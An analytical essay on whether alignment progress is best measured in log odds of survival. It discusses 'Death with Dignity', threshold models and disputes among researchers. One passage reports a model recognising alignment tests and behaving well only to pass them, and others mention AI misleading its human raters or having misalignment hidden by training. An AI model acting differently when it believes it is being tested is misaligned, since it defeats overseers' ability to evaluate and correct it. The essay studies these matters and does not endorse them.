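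MIRI's researchers didn't all share Yudkowsky's pessimism either. The colleague had surveyed them about a year earlier, and the five who replied, who may not represent the whole staff, gave probabilities of doom of 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Their estimates of the chance of survival therefore ranged from 34% (about −1 bit) to 2% (about −5.6 bits). One more bit would add almost 17 percentage points to the most optimistic estimate and about 2 to the most pessimistic.

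The colleague guessed that Yudkowsky wrote the post when he did because he and Soares had become gloomier over the years, were less sure which actions would help, and had come to think that survival was more likely if people working on the problem talked about it more candidly.

### A reframing or a new goal

Elsewhere in the discussion, a commenter described maximising dignity as a reframing of maximising the probability that humanity survives and flourishes. On this reading, the new name protects people from wishful thinking without changing the goal. Someone who needs to believe that her project will save the world is under pressure to overrate it, but she can judge its prospects honestly if she only needs it to add a bit of dignity.

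*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* gives a different interpretation. It describes a person who cares about survival but thinks nothing she can do has a decent chance of achieving it, so she is likely to do nothing. She has three options. She could change her psychology so that long odds don't discourage her, which would be best but is very hard. She could come to believe that survival is likely if she acts. Or she could change her goal from humanity surviving this century to raising the log odds of that through her own actions. She could then make any amount of progress toward her goal, instead of only succeeding or failing.

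On this account, Yudkowsky recommends changing one's goal because this does less damage than changing one's beliefs. A false belief about one's chances distorts the other beliefs that depend on it, which leads to bad predictions and silly decisions. The new goal has drawbacks too. The summary compares it to "trying to try", or aiming to make an effort instead of aiming at the result, and also notes that the best policy for the new goal may differ from the best policy for the old one.

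The two readings often give the same advice. Log odds rise whenever p rises, so a person choosing between projects whose effects are certain, all starting from her own baseline, will pick the same one under either goal. The readings differ on how hard to work as p changes. Someone whose goal really was log odds would have no reason to work harder when p is 50% than when it is 0.1%, and Yudkowsky says that he had a reason to. The comment he endorsed also describes a mindset that he found motivating, which lets people improve the chance of success bit by bit without becoming attached to a high chance of success. The reframing better describes what he believed. The change of goal may better describe what he asks of readers emotionally, since he tells them to stop focusing their feelings on survival.

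Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the alignment company Conjecture, compared the idea to reward shaping in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A system rewarded only for winning a long game may almost never win, and so learn nothing. Its trainers can add smaller rewards for progress, while still wanting it to win. Leahy thought that people who aim at dignity would do more to save the world than people who aim at saving it directly. The comparison also suggests a risk. A system can learn to collect the small rewards without ever winning, and people can do things that look dignified but don't raise the odds of survival.

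### Objections to the word

Jeffrey Ladish's *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* grants for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that the right response is to maximise the log odds of survival, but it objects to the name "death with dignity". When Ladish searched for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He finds the phrase depressing and thinks it would make him worse at raising the odds.

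His alternative comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind can try to limit her losses, but she will usually lose anyway. She does better to work out which cards could still win her the game, her "outs", and play as if she will draw one of them. Ladish thinks this is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, but with a mindset that leaves room for hope. A good player knows she will probably lose but keeps looking for a way to win until the game is over.

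Several commenters on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* preferred the original "death with dignity" framing. They pointed out that a *Magic* player knows what is in her deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive. Someone who stakes everything on the one way she can see may ruin others she hasn't noticed. One commenter also expected that people who had come to terms with probable death early would be steadier if a real chance appeared late, when others were panicking for the first time.

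Another commenter defended dignity as a measure because it is easier to judge than survival. If two plans both seem to leave the chance of survival at 0%, a person may still see that one is worth three units of dignity and the other four. The commenter compared this to tidying up a program when you don't know where the bugs are. The measure works only if people take dignity to mean acting sanely and caring about the result. If they take it to mean not making a fuss, they will choose the wrong plans.

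Ladish answered that too few people were trying to come up with good plans at all. He said a leading alignment researcher had told him it was demotivating to hear Yudkowsky constantly say that every plan will fail. The reply was that plans that do great damage are much easier to find than plans that work, so a slogan could do harm overall even if it persuaded only a few people to try something drastic.

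One commenter's objection to "outs" also applies to log odds. A drastic action that raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points might be worth a great deal of pain, while one that raises it by 0.02 points might not be, yet a player who cares only about winning should take either. Both actions also gain about one bit in log odds if the first starts from a 2% chance and the second from 0.02%.

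People also reported opposite effects from Yudkowsky's post. One reader said its attitude was tantamount to giving up. Another couldn't face the news without feeling terrible and said they intended to go drinking. But one said the post had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, because it showed that they couldn't leave the problem to the experts, and another said it had prompted a fairly radical change in the direction of their life. These people felt strongly enough to comment, so their reports don't show which effect was more common, but they do make it unlikely that one framing suits everyone. A commenter under Ladish's post had needed a period of mourning and acceptance in 2017, but didn't want to be in that mood every hour while working.

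Hardly anyone in this argument questioned the unit. One reader of Ladish's post did ask why people talked about log odds instead of plain probability. One reply was that a number like 32 is easier to think about than a decimal with more than thirty zeros. Another was that log odds are convenient for updating beliefs, because each bit of evidence adds one bit to the log odds. The reader accepted that log odds were useful but still suspected the term was jargon, since everyone understands probability. The point about evidence is correct, but it gives no reason to think that a piece of alignment research adds the same number of bits whether the problem is hard or easy.

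## Whether the same progress adds the same log odds everywhere

Log odds are a natural unit for alignment work only if a piece of work adds about the same number of bits in a hard world as in an easy one. The logistic success curve assumes this. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagreed with most of the factual claims in "Death with Dignity" but liked its unit, gave a short argument for it in the comments.

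### The threshold model

Suppose humanity survives if the quality of its alignment research exceeds some threshold, T, and not otherwise. Nobody can predict the quality exactly, because it depends on which ideas people happen to have, how well they carry them out and how much time they get. Call the average quality m, and suppose that the actual quality varies around m in a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve like the normal distribution but with somewhat fatter tails. A number s measures the width of the curve. The survival probability is the chance that quality ends up above T:

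p = 1/(1 + e^(−(m − T)/s))

The odds of survival are then e^((m − T)/s), so the natural log odds are (m − T)/s. Raising m by s therefore adds 1 to the natural log odds, or 1.44 bits, whatever the value of T.

A research programme that raises m by 2s adds 2.9 bits to the log odds of survival. If T is 6.9s above the starting value of m, the programme raises the survival probability from 0.1% to 0.73%. If T equals the starting value, the probability rises from 50% to 88%, and if T is 4.6s below it, from 99% to 99.86%. People who disagree widely about T, such as Christiano's imagined pair, one with a P(doom) of 99% and the other 20%, can still agree that the programme adds 2.9 bits.

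Christiano made this claim under strict conditions, including that s is the same in hard and easy worlds. In many kinds of project, though, uncertainty grows with the size of the job. If s is proportional to T, a unit of progress adds a tenth as many bits when the threshold is ten times as high.

Another assumption is that research changes the average quality, m, but not the spread, s. Suppose a funder switches from steady work to one speculative programme, which leaves m unchanged but doubles s. This halves the log odds, which moves the survival probability towards 50%. In a hard world, it rises from 0.1% to 3.1%, a gain of five bits. At 50% nothing changes, and in an easy world it falls from 99% to 91%, a loss of 3.3 bits. Yudkowsky would reply that desperate schemes usually do harm, which in this model means that they also lower m.

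### Thin tails and fat tails

The logistic shape also matters. If quality varies normally, one standard deviation of progress adds 2.4 bits of log odds when m starts one standard deviation below the threshold, and 4.1 bits when m starts three below. The tail of a normal curve shrinks by a larger factor with each step away from the middle, so the same progress multiplies the probability by more when m starts further below the threshold.

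The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very fat tails, has the opposite effect. Its unit of width is set so that half of all outcomes fall within one unit of the centre. Moving from one unit below the threshold up to it adds 1.6 bits, but moving from 30 units below to 29 adds only 0.05. Far from the threshold, the survival probability is roughly proportional to one over the remaining distance, so gaining one bit requires halving that distance, for example from 30 units to 15.

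The fairest comparison for hard worlds starts each distribution at a survival probability of 0.1%:

| How quality varies | Distance to the threshold | Survival after one unit of progress | Bits gained | Bits from the same step at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.1 units | 1.83% | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Logistic | 6.9 units | 0.27% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Cauchy | 318 units | 0.1003% | 0.005 | 1.6 |

With normal variation, a hard world is only a few units of progress from the threshold, and progress there adds more bits than in an intermediate world. With Cauchy variation, the threshold is so far away that survival depends almost entirely on extreme luck, and ordinary progress hardly changes the chance of surviving. The difference between the distributions is even larger in probability points. A unit of progress at 50% adds about 20 times as many points as one at 0.1% with normal variation, 135 times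 as many with logistic variation and 79,000 times as many with Cauchy variation.

Yudkowsky's hope for a lucky surprise sounds more like the Cauchy case, but he also expects earlier work to decide whether anyone can use the surprise. In the threshold model, work and luck add together, and a surprise that covers 318 units would almost always have been enough without the one unit from the work. For the work to keep its value in bits, it has to multiply the chance of survival after a surprise. That could be true, but it is a separate claim from the threshold model.

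If research quality is the sum of many small, independent contributions, it should be roughly normal, at least near the middle. If it depends mainly on one or two big insights, fat tails are more plausible. The logistic distribution lies between these cases. Its tail shrinks by a constant factor with each unit of distance, and with any tail like that, the same progress adds the same number of bits of log odds in hard worlds.

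Evidence from other projects is unlikely to settle the question. With their widths matched, the normal and logistic curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, so it would take a very large number of projects with middling odds to tell them apart. Five standard deviations below the threshold, the normal curve gives a survival probability of about 0.00003% and the matched logistic curve gives about 0.02%, roughly 700 times as high. But under either curve, so few projects that far below the threshold succeed that their successes would provide little evidence.

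### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014) also starts from a threshold but reaches a result that favours probability points. He supposes that people solve a problem completely once they have spent D resources on it, and not at all before then. Only D is uncertain. He is interested in problems where we don't know D even to the nearest factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a precise description of human values.

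For such a problem, he suggests spreading the probability evenly over the plausible range of D on a logarithmic scale. If the range runs from x to y, the chance of success by the time people have spent z is ln(z/x)/ln(y/x). If alignment will take between 1,000 and 1,000,000 person-years, each doubling of effort within that range adds ten percentage points, whether it goes from 2,000 to 4,000 or from 200,000 to 400,000. But a doubling that raises the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 1.17 bits of log odds, while one that raises it from 40% to 50% adds 0.58.

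Christiano fixes the difficulty and lets the quality of research vary, so luck still affects the outcome. In Cotton-Barratt's model, fixing the difficulty D removes all luck. The survival probability in any one world is 0 until spending reaches D and 1 afterwards, which is the threshold model with s equal to zero. Doubling effort leaves the log odds unchanged in most worlds, but moves them from minus infinity to plus infinity in the worlds where spending crosses D. The steady gain of ten points per doubling appears only when we average over all the worlds.

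The same progress can therefore add the same number of bits everywhere only if some luck remains after we know how hard the problem is. Some surely does, since a field can be lucky or unlucky in the people it attracts. Cotton-Barratt accepts that treating the difficulty D as fixed is a simplification, though he doubts that dropping this assumption would change his expectations much. If the luck is small compared with our uncertainty about the difficulty, work adds almost all of its value in the worlds where the problem is just within reach.

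He also describes cases where equal doublings aren't equally useful. If a task has one part that predictably takes 1,000 units of resources and another part of unknown difficulty, using fewer than 1,000 units can't solve it. An alignment method that requires developers to rebuild their training systems from scratch might be like this. If AI arrives before they could finish, the first half of the rebuilding adds nothing by itself.

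### A chain of steps

Progress could also add a constant number of bits for a reason that doesn't involve a threshold. Suppose several things must all go right for humanity to survive. Yudkowsky's story about DeepMind can be read this way: researchers have to detect that a system is dangerous, somebody has to know how to build a safe one, the managers have to wait for it, and rival companies have to hold back too. If the chances of these steps, each given the ones before it, are 20%, 10%, 50% and 10%, the chance of all four is 0.1%.

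Howes worked out the log odds of such a product. He was writing about extinction, which in the model he started from requires a disaster to begin, to spread and then to kill everyone, but the algebra also works for survival. If p is the product of the steps p₁ to p_J, then:

log odds of survival = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_J − log(1 − p)

When p is small, the last term is almost zero, so the log odds are nearly the sum of the logs of the steps' probabilities. At a survival probability of 0.1%, the last term is about 0.001 bits. Doubling the chance of any one step therefore adds about one bit, even in a world where the other steps are a hundred times less likely.

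If survival requires several steps to all succeed, doubling the probability of one step doubles the survival probability p. This supports measuring progress by the logarithm of p, which is close to log odds only in hard worlds, where p is low. The doubling adds 1.17 bits of log odds if it raises p from 10% to 20%, and 3.5 bits if it raises p from 45% to 90%. The gain also depends on how likely the step already was to succeed. Raising a step from 95% to 97.5% is worth 0.04 bits in a hard world, where the other steps are unlikely to all succeed. If every other step is certain, the same improvement halves the chance of doom and is worth 1.04 bits.

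The formula also assumes that work on one step doesn't change the chance of success at the others. A clearer warning might make researchers more likely to detect the danger and managers more likely to act on it. If it raises the chance of success at the first step from 20% to 40% and at the third from 50% to 75%, it triples the chance of survival, a gain of about 1.6 bits.

Humanity may also have several separate ways to survive, any one of which would be enough. A new way to survive then adds roughly a fixed number of points. One with an independent 0.1% chance of working raises the survival probability from 0.1% to 0.2% in a hard world, a full bit, but only from 50% to 50.05% in an intermediate world, or 0.003 bits. By contrast, if there are many independent attempts, each with a tiny chance, doubling their number nearly doubles the chance of survival, which adds about one bit in any hard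 world. So whether research adds similar points or similar log odds in different worlds depends partly on whether it adds attempts or strengthens a step that every attempt depends on.

Howes suggested only that the formula might help someone trying to minimise the log odds of extinction to choose between steps. He didn't know how many extinction risks pass through a series of stages.

### The same curve in tests and contests

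Other fields use the same formula, which makes it look more natural for alignment than it may be. In the Rasch model, the log odds that a person answers a test question correctly are her ability minus the question's difficulty. If one person's ability is one unit higher than another's, her odds are higher by the same factor on every question. Ability corresponds to m in the threshold model, and difficulty corresponds to T.

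Rasch thought that a proper measurement should compare two people in the same way whichever questions they answer. People who use his model treat this as a requirement for a good test, so when a question doesn't fit, they change the test rather than the model. This makes sense for an exam, where the examiner chooses the questions. Alignment researchers can't remove the worlds where their work doesn't fit the model, so the success of Rasch models in testing is little evidence that the same progress adds the same log odds in every world.

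Two common criticisms of the Rasch model also apply to alignment. First, some questions separate strong and weak students more sharply than others, which corresponds to s differing between worlds. Second, weak students can guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a student who knows nothing has a 25% chance of answering correctly, but under the Rasch model her chance could fall towards zero.

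Suppose that humanity has a 1% chance of surviving by luck, however bad its research is. Work that would have doubled the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% without that luck raises it only from 1.10% to 1.20%, a gain of 0.13 bits. A very pessimistic person who thinks there is even a small chance of surviving by luck should therefore expect alignment research to add far fewer bits in a hard world than the threshold model implies.

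Economists use similar formulas for contests, in which rivals spend resources to win a prize. In one common version, the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two sides' efforts, raised to some power. If we think of alignment as a contest between safety work and work that makes AI more capable, and the power is 1, then doubling the number of safety researchers from 100 to 200 adds one bit to the log odds of success, however large the opposing effort is. Against 1,000 researchers working on capabilities, the chance of success rises from 9.1% to 16.7%, and against 100,000 it rises from 0.1% to 0.2%.

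Another version uses the difference between the efforts instead of the ratio, so each extra researcher adds the same number of bits however many there already are. With the ratio, one more researcher adds 0.014 bits to a field of 100 and 0.00014 bits to a field of 10,000. In both versions, the same progress adds the same number of bits whether opposition is stronger or weaker, because both assume a logistic curve from the start. They differ in what counts as the same amount of progress.

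### Research that helps in only some worlds

All of these models assume that a piece of research adds the same amount of useful progress in every world. Much alignment research probably doesn't. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model to produce answers like the ones people rated highly. Improving it could add a lot of progress in an easy world, where existing techniques are nearly good enough. But if the method stops working once AI systems can mislead the people rating them, improving it may add nothing in a hard world, however skilfully researchers do it.

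The number of bits that alignment work adds depends on how the chance of survival is spread across scenarios. Suppose someone thinks humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival and a method has a 10% chance of scaling to very capable systems. She is considering work that doubles the odds of survival if the method scales and has no effect otherwise. If she thinks survival is equally likely whether or not the method scales, the work raises her overall probability of survival to 0.11%, a gain of 0.14 bits. But if she thinks humanity survives only if the method scales, the survival probability if it scales is 1%. The work raises that to nearly 2% and her overall probability to 0.198%, a gain of almost one bit.

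Research can also add no bits in easy worlds. A theory of how to align systems far beyond human ability might be essential in a hard world, but nobody would need it in a world where ordinary training already produces safe systems.

Some approaches may have no chance of working. Cotton-Barratt's model assumes that the problem can be solved, and a reader of the Global Priorities Project post asked what to do when it might be impossible. Cotton-Barratt answered that if there is a probability q that it is possible, the work is worth exactly q times its value if we were sure. This is a simple discount in probability points, but it sets a ceiling on the log odds. Someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that alignment is possible can't assign more than a 1% chance to survival through alignment work, so her log odds can't rise above −6.6 bits however much work people do.

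As the overall survival probability approaches its ceiling, each project of the same size adds less to the overall log odds than the one before. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 1% chance that alignment is possible, and a 10% chance of survival if it is, which makes the overall chance of survival 0.1%. A project that adds one bit in the worlds where alignment is possible adds 0.86 bits overall. The next three projects of the same size add 0.76, 0.62 and 0.45 bits. In the possible worlds, log odds still rise in a straight line, but the pessimist's overall log odds level off well below even odds.

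Failed work can still help people choose what to do next. Another reader imagined an engineer who gives a bridge a 25% chance of being able to meet its requirements, then lowers this to below 10% after working on it without success. That drop is justified only if the work had at least a two-thirds chance of succeeding on a possible bridge. Similarly, research that would probably have worked if an approach were sound can persuade people to leave the approach when it fails, even though it doesn't make the approach more likely to work. Years of vague work on a doomed approach would neither improve its chances nor give people a reason to leave it.

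Research may even raise the probability of survival in some worlds and lower it in others. Suppose a safety technique also makes AI products more useful, which attracts investment and shortens the time left for other research. Suppose also that the lost time reduces progress by 0.5 in every world, measured in units of s. If the technique contributes 1 in an easy world and 0.2 in a hard one, it adds a net 0.7 bits in the easy world and subtracts 0.4 in the hard one. A technique that hides signs of misalignment without removing it could be worse still. There might be little to hide in an easy world, but in a hard world the technique could persuade a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

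## Agreeing on progress while disagreeing about doom

Christiano's first reason for liking log odds was that they help people with very different views about alignment talk to each other. He wrote that it should be much easier to agree that a piece of work reduces doom by one bit than to agree that it cuts doom by 50%. Another reader was surprised and asked whether he had ever seen this help in a conversation, and Christiano offered the threshold model in reply.

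Christiano replied with an example in which Yudkowsky puts the risk of doom at 99% and Christiano puts it at 20%. Researchers then solve ontology identification, the problem of making sense of how a model represents the world even when its concepts are alien to us. Both men consider this problem extremely important, and the solution looks practical and suggests ways to attack other big theoretical problems. If this were an "incredible smashing success", Christiano says, his own estimate might fall from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%.

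| Measure | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| P(doom) | 20% → 10% | 99% → 98% |
| Gain in probability points | 10 | 1 |
| Share of the risk removed | 50% | 1% |
| Proportional rise in the chance of survival | 12.5% | 100% |
| Gain in log odds | 1.17 bits | 1.01 bits |

The breakthrough looks ten times as good to Christiano as to Yudkowsky in probability points, and about fifty times as good by the share of the risk it removes. By the proportional rise in the chance of survival, it looks eight times as good to Yudkowsky as to Christiano. They nearly agree only when they measure it in bits, and rounding could explain the remaining difference. A gain of 1.17 bits would lower Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk from 99% to 97.8%, which most people would report as 98%.

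Christiano thinks arguments about the value of alignment work mix up how much the work helps to solve the problem with whether humanity is so doomed anyway that the help doesn't matter. Probability points combine the two. In the rule for small steps, the gain in log odds measures how much the work helps, while the factor p(1 − p) depends only on the baseline. That factor is 0.16 for Christiano and 0.0099 for Yudkowsky, so a small improvement that both value equally in bits is worth about 16 times as many points to Christiano.

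He thought that bits mostly captured the first question, and that this was "not where the real disagreement is". His example can't show that he was right, because he supplied both men's figures himself. If Yudkowsky had thought the breakthrough would reduce the risk only from 99% to 98.9%, it would have been worth 0.14 bits to him, about an eighth of its value to Christiano.

### A lock and a long swim

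Another participant explained the idea with a combination lock. Two people are trying to open it in the dark and can't see how many dials it has. If they learn that the first digit is 3, they have narrowed ten possibilities to one, which is log₂10, or 3.32 bits, of progress. One thinks the lock has three dials, so they need 6.64 more bits. The other thinks it has ten, so they need 29.88 more. Both agree that learning the first digit was 3.32 bits of progress.

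They would disagree about the gain in percentage points. With three dials, the first digit raises the chance that a random guess opens the lock from 0.1% to 1%. With ten dials, it raises the chance from one in ten billion to one in a billion, a gain of about 0.00000009 percentage points.

Log odds suit the lock only while the chance of opening it is small, as with any chain of steps that must all go right. The last digit gives 3.32 bits of information, like the others, but learning it makes opening the lock certain, which raises the log odds from −3.17 bits to infinity.

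The same participant suggested that optimists and pessimists might agree in this way about reinforcement learning from human feedback. It saves people from writing a reward function by hand, which is progress. A pessimist can accept this and still expect humanity to die from the remaining problems, such as systems that learn goals their trainers never intended.

A third participant described people swimming for their lives after a plane crash in the ocean. They know the shore is to the west but not how far away it is. An optimist thinks it is just over the horizon, and a pessimist thinks it is a thousand miles off. The two can agree on how far they have swum, and they can agree that the dignified thing to do is swim west as far as they can.

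Both stories assume that people can recognise progress. The lock-pickers know that 3 is the correct digit, and the swimmers know which way is west. The swimmers also measure their progress in miles, and converting miles to bits requires something like the threshold model. Even the shared advice is doubtful, since a swimmer who is sure that the shore is a thousand miles away might do better to save her strength and hope for a ship.

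### Whether anyone can estimate the bits

The reader who had questioned Christiano found his explanation and the lock example useful, but had also wondered what log odds added to other ways of stating a probability, apart from being more motivating. Log odds might make the mathematics easier if people were measuring precise probabilities, but the reader had never seen an argument about the chance of success rigorous enough for mathematics to be useful.

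Nobody has a precise estimate of P(doom), and the imprecision is severe at extreme baselines. Someone who says that her P(doom) is 99% might mean anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, a range of 1.6 bits. Christiano's breakthrough would be smaller than her rounding error, so she can't find its value by comparing two rounded estimates. She can instead estimate directly how much the work multiplies the odds of survival, and she doesn't have to settle the baseline to give a rough answer such as "about double". Christiano tentatively thought that log odds gave better intuitions about the size of effects and made it easier to compare projects.

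The change in P(doom) can also mislead because it partly reflects news about how hard alignment is. Christiano's breakthrough gives researchers a new method, but it also suggests that the remaining problems are more tractable than they had thought. People with different baselines can easily agree on how many bits a piece of news carries. If both men think a result is twice as likely to turn up in a future where humanity survives as in one where it doesn't, then by Bayes' rule each should double his odds of survival.

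But news by itself doesn't make humanity safer, and a funder can't count on the news being good. Suppose an experiment has an even chance of succeeding and would affect Christiano's estimate only through what it revealed. If success would raise his survival probability from 80% to 90%, failure must lower it to 70%, because the average has to stay at 80%. A funder should therefore leave out the part of the 1.17 bits that is only news.

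### Disputes about how much research helps

Christiano's claim about where the disagreement lies fits badly with the post he was commenting on. In that post, Yudkowsky dismissed Christiano's own research as too elaborate to have any chance of working in practice before DeepMind destroyed the world. He also defended MIRI's failed attempt at the hard problems as better than picking easy, irrelevant ones and creating an illusion of progress. These are judgements about how much research helps, and Christiano's example leaves them out because it begins after the breakthrough.

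Suppose Christiano gives his kind of research a 30% chance of producing the breakthrough and Yudkowsky gives it 0.1%. If failure leaves the risk where it was, the expected gain is 3 points by Christiano's estimate and 0.001 by Yudkowsky's. Their baselines account for a factor of 10 in that gap, and their opinions of the research for a factor of 300. In bits, the gains are 0.29 and 0.0015, so Christiano still values the work almost 200 times as highly.

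Similar disputes broke out among alignment researchers in late 2025. One concerned mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their answers. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described his Google DeepMind team's move away from the goal of reverse-engineering networks and towards safety problems in today's models. The team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers can easily fool themselves about whether they are making progress.

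The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a network's internal activity into parts that people might be able to interpret. The researchers improved the tool by their own technical measures but didn't know what the improvements meant. They tested a prediction that classifiers built with the tool would handle unfamiliar data better, and it turned out to be mostly false. They now recommend proxy tasks, measurable tasks chosen so that success would make a researcher believe she was closer to the real goal.

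Their main example shows how badly a measure of progress can mislead. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. But the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When interpretability researchers partly suppressed its internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

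A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complained that many safety researchers had become "marginalist", and that large parts of the field weren't even trying to do work that could solve misalignment. The commenter later clarified that the complaint was mainly about other work, including research meant to persuade politicians, and that pragmatic interpretability was more principled. One person replied that some people expect marginal work to reduce the risk substantially, since most progress in the world happens that way. Another didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought marginal work could still greatly reduce the risk.

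They then argued about whether the work helps at all. The critic thought only two areas seemed robustly good, mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems). The critic couldn't tell whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, tests of dangerous capabilities and nearly all governance work were good, bad or neutral on average. The main opponent accepted that any part of the field had at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but believed that marginal work as a whole reduced the expected risk substantially. In 2022, human feedback had been the example of something that optimists and pessimists could both call progress.

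The critic's P(doom) was below 50%, so pessimism about survival doesn't explain the critic's doubts. The opponent had assumed it was higher because, on a logistic success curve, many different things should help when the chance of survival is near the middle. Christiano's imagined pessimist doubts the value of a project because he thinks humanity is doomed anyway, while the critic doubts that the project adds any bits.

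### How far the swimmers have come

A second dispute followed *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025). Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thought that most language models of the time were "pretty well aligned". He imagined choosing between what Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, would want if it knew more and thought longer, and what a typical person would want under the same conditions. He thought it would be a close call and that he would probably choose Claude.

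One commenter estimated that Opus 3 had crossed "not more than one millionth" of the distance to a typical person's values. In the commenter's view, the model plays a kind character, but whatever preferences lie underneath would lead to an outcome no human would want. The commenter compared Hubinger to the builders of BACON, an early program that searched data for numerical patterns, who greatly overestimated their progress towards an artificial scientist. The swimmers in the 2022 thread agreed on how far they had swum, but Hubinger and this commenter disagree about how far alignment has come.

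Hubinger didn't conclude that future models would be easy to align, because he thought researchers had yet to meet the hardest parts of the problem, such as overseeing systems whose work people can't check, or training models on long tasks that reward them for acquiring resources and power. He had become more optimistic about one danger, that a model might become misaligned simply by learning to predict text. Two years earlier he had put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this at 5–10%, and now he put it at 1–5%. Using the midpoints, that is a gain of about 1.4 bits on that danger alone, but most of it reflects new information rather than progress, since larger models were turning out as he had predicted.

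Another commenter was much more confident, and thought current investment was enough for people outside Anthropic to work on something else. The plan was to use each aligned model to help align a slightly more capable successor. Hubinger hoped this would work but worried that capabilities were growing exponentially, which would widen the gap between each model and the next. Someone else asked what units he was using, since the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. Elo ratings are a log odds scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1 of winning, and the best models' ratings had been rising at a fairly steady rate. Hubinger answered that the length of the tasks models could complete, and the revenue they earned, had grown exponentially. Neither Elo ratings nor these measures directly show how hard it is for people to oversee the next model.

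Researchers who attempt the hard parts don't always know why their work fails. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, also of Anthropic, reported little progress on supervising AI on difficult tasks without clear-cut answers, despite spending much of 2025 on it. His team didn't really know why. Its best guess was that the tasks it had reliable answers for didn't benefit from reasoning.

The two questions Christiano separated may not be independent. The critic in the interpretability thread thought many LessWrong readers had a high P(doom) largely because they doubted that marginal work helps. P(doom) already includes a guess about how much future research will achieve.

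Suppose two people agree that if alignment research stopped today, humanity's log odds of survival would be −7 bits, a chance of about 0.8%. Both expect ten more research programmes before dangerous systems arrive. One thinks each programme adds a bit, which brings the log odds to +3 bits and her P(doom) to 11%. The other thinks each adds a tenth of a bit, which brings the log odds to −6 bits and his P(doom) to 98.5%. They are slightly further apart on doom than Christiano and Yudkowsky in the example, entirely because they disagree about how many bits each programme adds.

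## When the choice of measure changes which project wins

Probability points and log odds often rank projects in the same order, so a person choosing between projects can ignore the difference in those cases. One reader of "Death with Dignity" asked whether its advice differed from maxipok, and why Yudkowsky had used logarithms. For someone with a single overall survival probability, the advice is the same.

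### The same ranking from one baseline

Suppose her overall survival probability is p₀. One project would raise it to a and another to b, where a is larger than b. The first project gains a − p₀ points, which is more than the second project's gain of b − p₀.

The project that ends at probability a also gains more log odds. Since a is larger than b, 1 − a is smaller than 1 − b, so the odds a/(1 − a) are higher than b/(1 − b), and so is their logarithm. Each project's gain is its final log odds minus the log odds of p₀, and subtracting the same number from both doesn't change their order.

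The proof uses only the fact that log odds rise with the probability p, so it works at any baseline and for any other scale that rises with p. Someone unsure what a project will achieve can average the possible values of p before comparing.

The two measures can still differ on how much better the winner is, which matters when projects have different prices. Suppose the survival probability p₀ is 10%, and one project would raise it to 20% for $1 million while another would raise it to 31% for $2 million. The more expensive project gains more probability points per million dollars (10.5 versus 10), but the cheaper one gains more bits of log odds per million (1.17 versus 1.01). A funder can avoid this problem by asking what survival probability her whole budget would reach. With $2 million, she would compare 31% with what she could reach by funding the cheaper project and putting the second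 million to its best use.

The choice of measure can change the ranking only if the gains start from different baselines. This happens when two people compare their estimates, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did in Christiano's example. It also happens when one person gives each possible world its own survival probability and adds up a project's effects across the worlds.

### Two projects in two worlds

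Suppose a pessimist gives 90% credence to a hard world, where the probability of survival is 0.1%, and 10% to an intermediate world, where it is 50%. Her overall probability of survival is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.09%. She can fund either Project A, which adds one bit of log odds only in the intermediate world, or Project B, which adds one bit only in the hard world.

Project A raises the chance of survival in the intermediate world from 50% to 66.7%. She gives that world 10% credence, so the overall gain is 1.67 percentage points. Project B raises the chance of survival in the hard world from 0.1% to just under 0.2%. She gives that world 90% credence, so the overall gain is 0.09 points. A's gain is about 19 times as large.

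She could instead convert her overall probability to log odds. Project A raises that probability from 5.09% to 6.76%, and B raises it to 5.18%. Or she could average the bits each project adds in each world, weighted by her credences.

| Measure | Project A | Project B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points of overall survival probability | 1.67 | 0.09 | A, by 19 to 1 |
| Log odds of the overall probability | 0.43 bits | 0.027 bits | A, by 16 to 1 |
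| Bits in each world, averaged | 0.1 bits | 0.9 bits | B, by 9 to 1 |

The two log odds measures therefore disagree. Yudkowsky defined dignity in terms of humanity's log odds of survival. If he meant the log odds of one overall probability, the pessimist should fund A. Another reader of his post argued that someone who thinks in log odds has no special reason to pursue actions that pay off if humanity's odds of survival are closer to even than she believes, because her effect on the log odds is the same whatever the odds are. That is true only if she averages bits, which may or may not be rational.

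Epidemiologists run into the same difficulty with the odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome with a treatment divided by the odds without it. A gain of one bit is an odds ratio of 2. In *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2019) describe an imaginary drug trial in a population that is a quarter men and three-quarters women. The drug raises the risk of the outcome from 50% to 75% in men and from 25% to 50% in women, which triples the odds in both groups. In the whole population, the risk rises from 31.25% to 56.25%, which multiplies the odds by only 2.83. No weighted average of the two groups' odds ratios can equal 2.83, because both are 3. In bits, the drug adds 1.58 for each sex and 1.50 overall.

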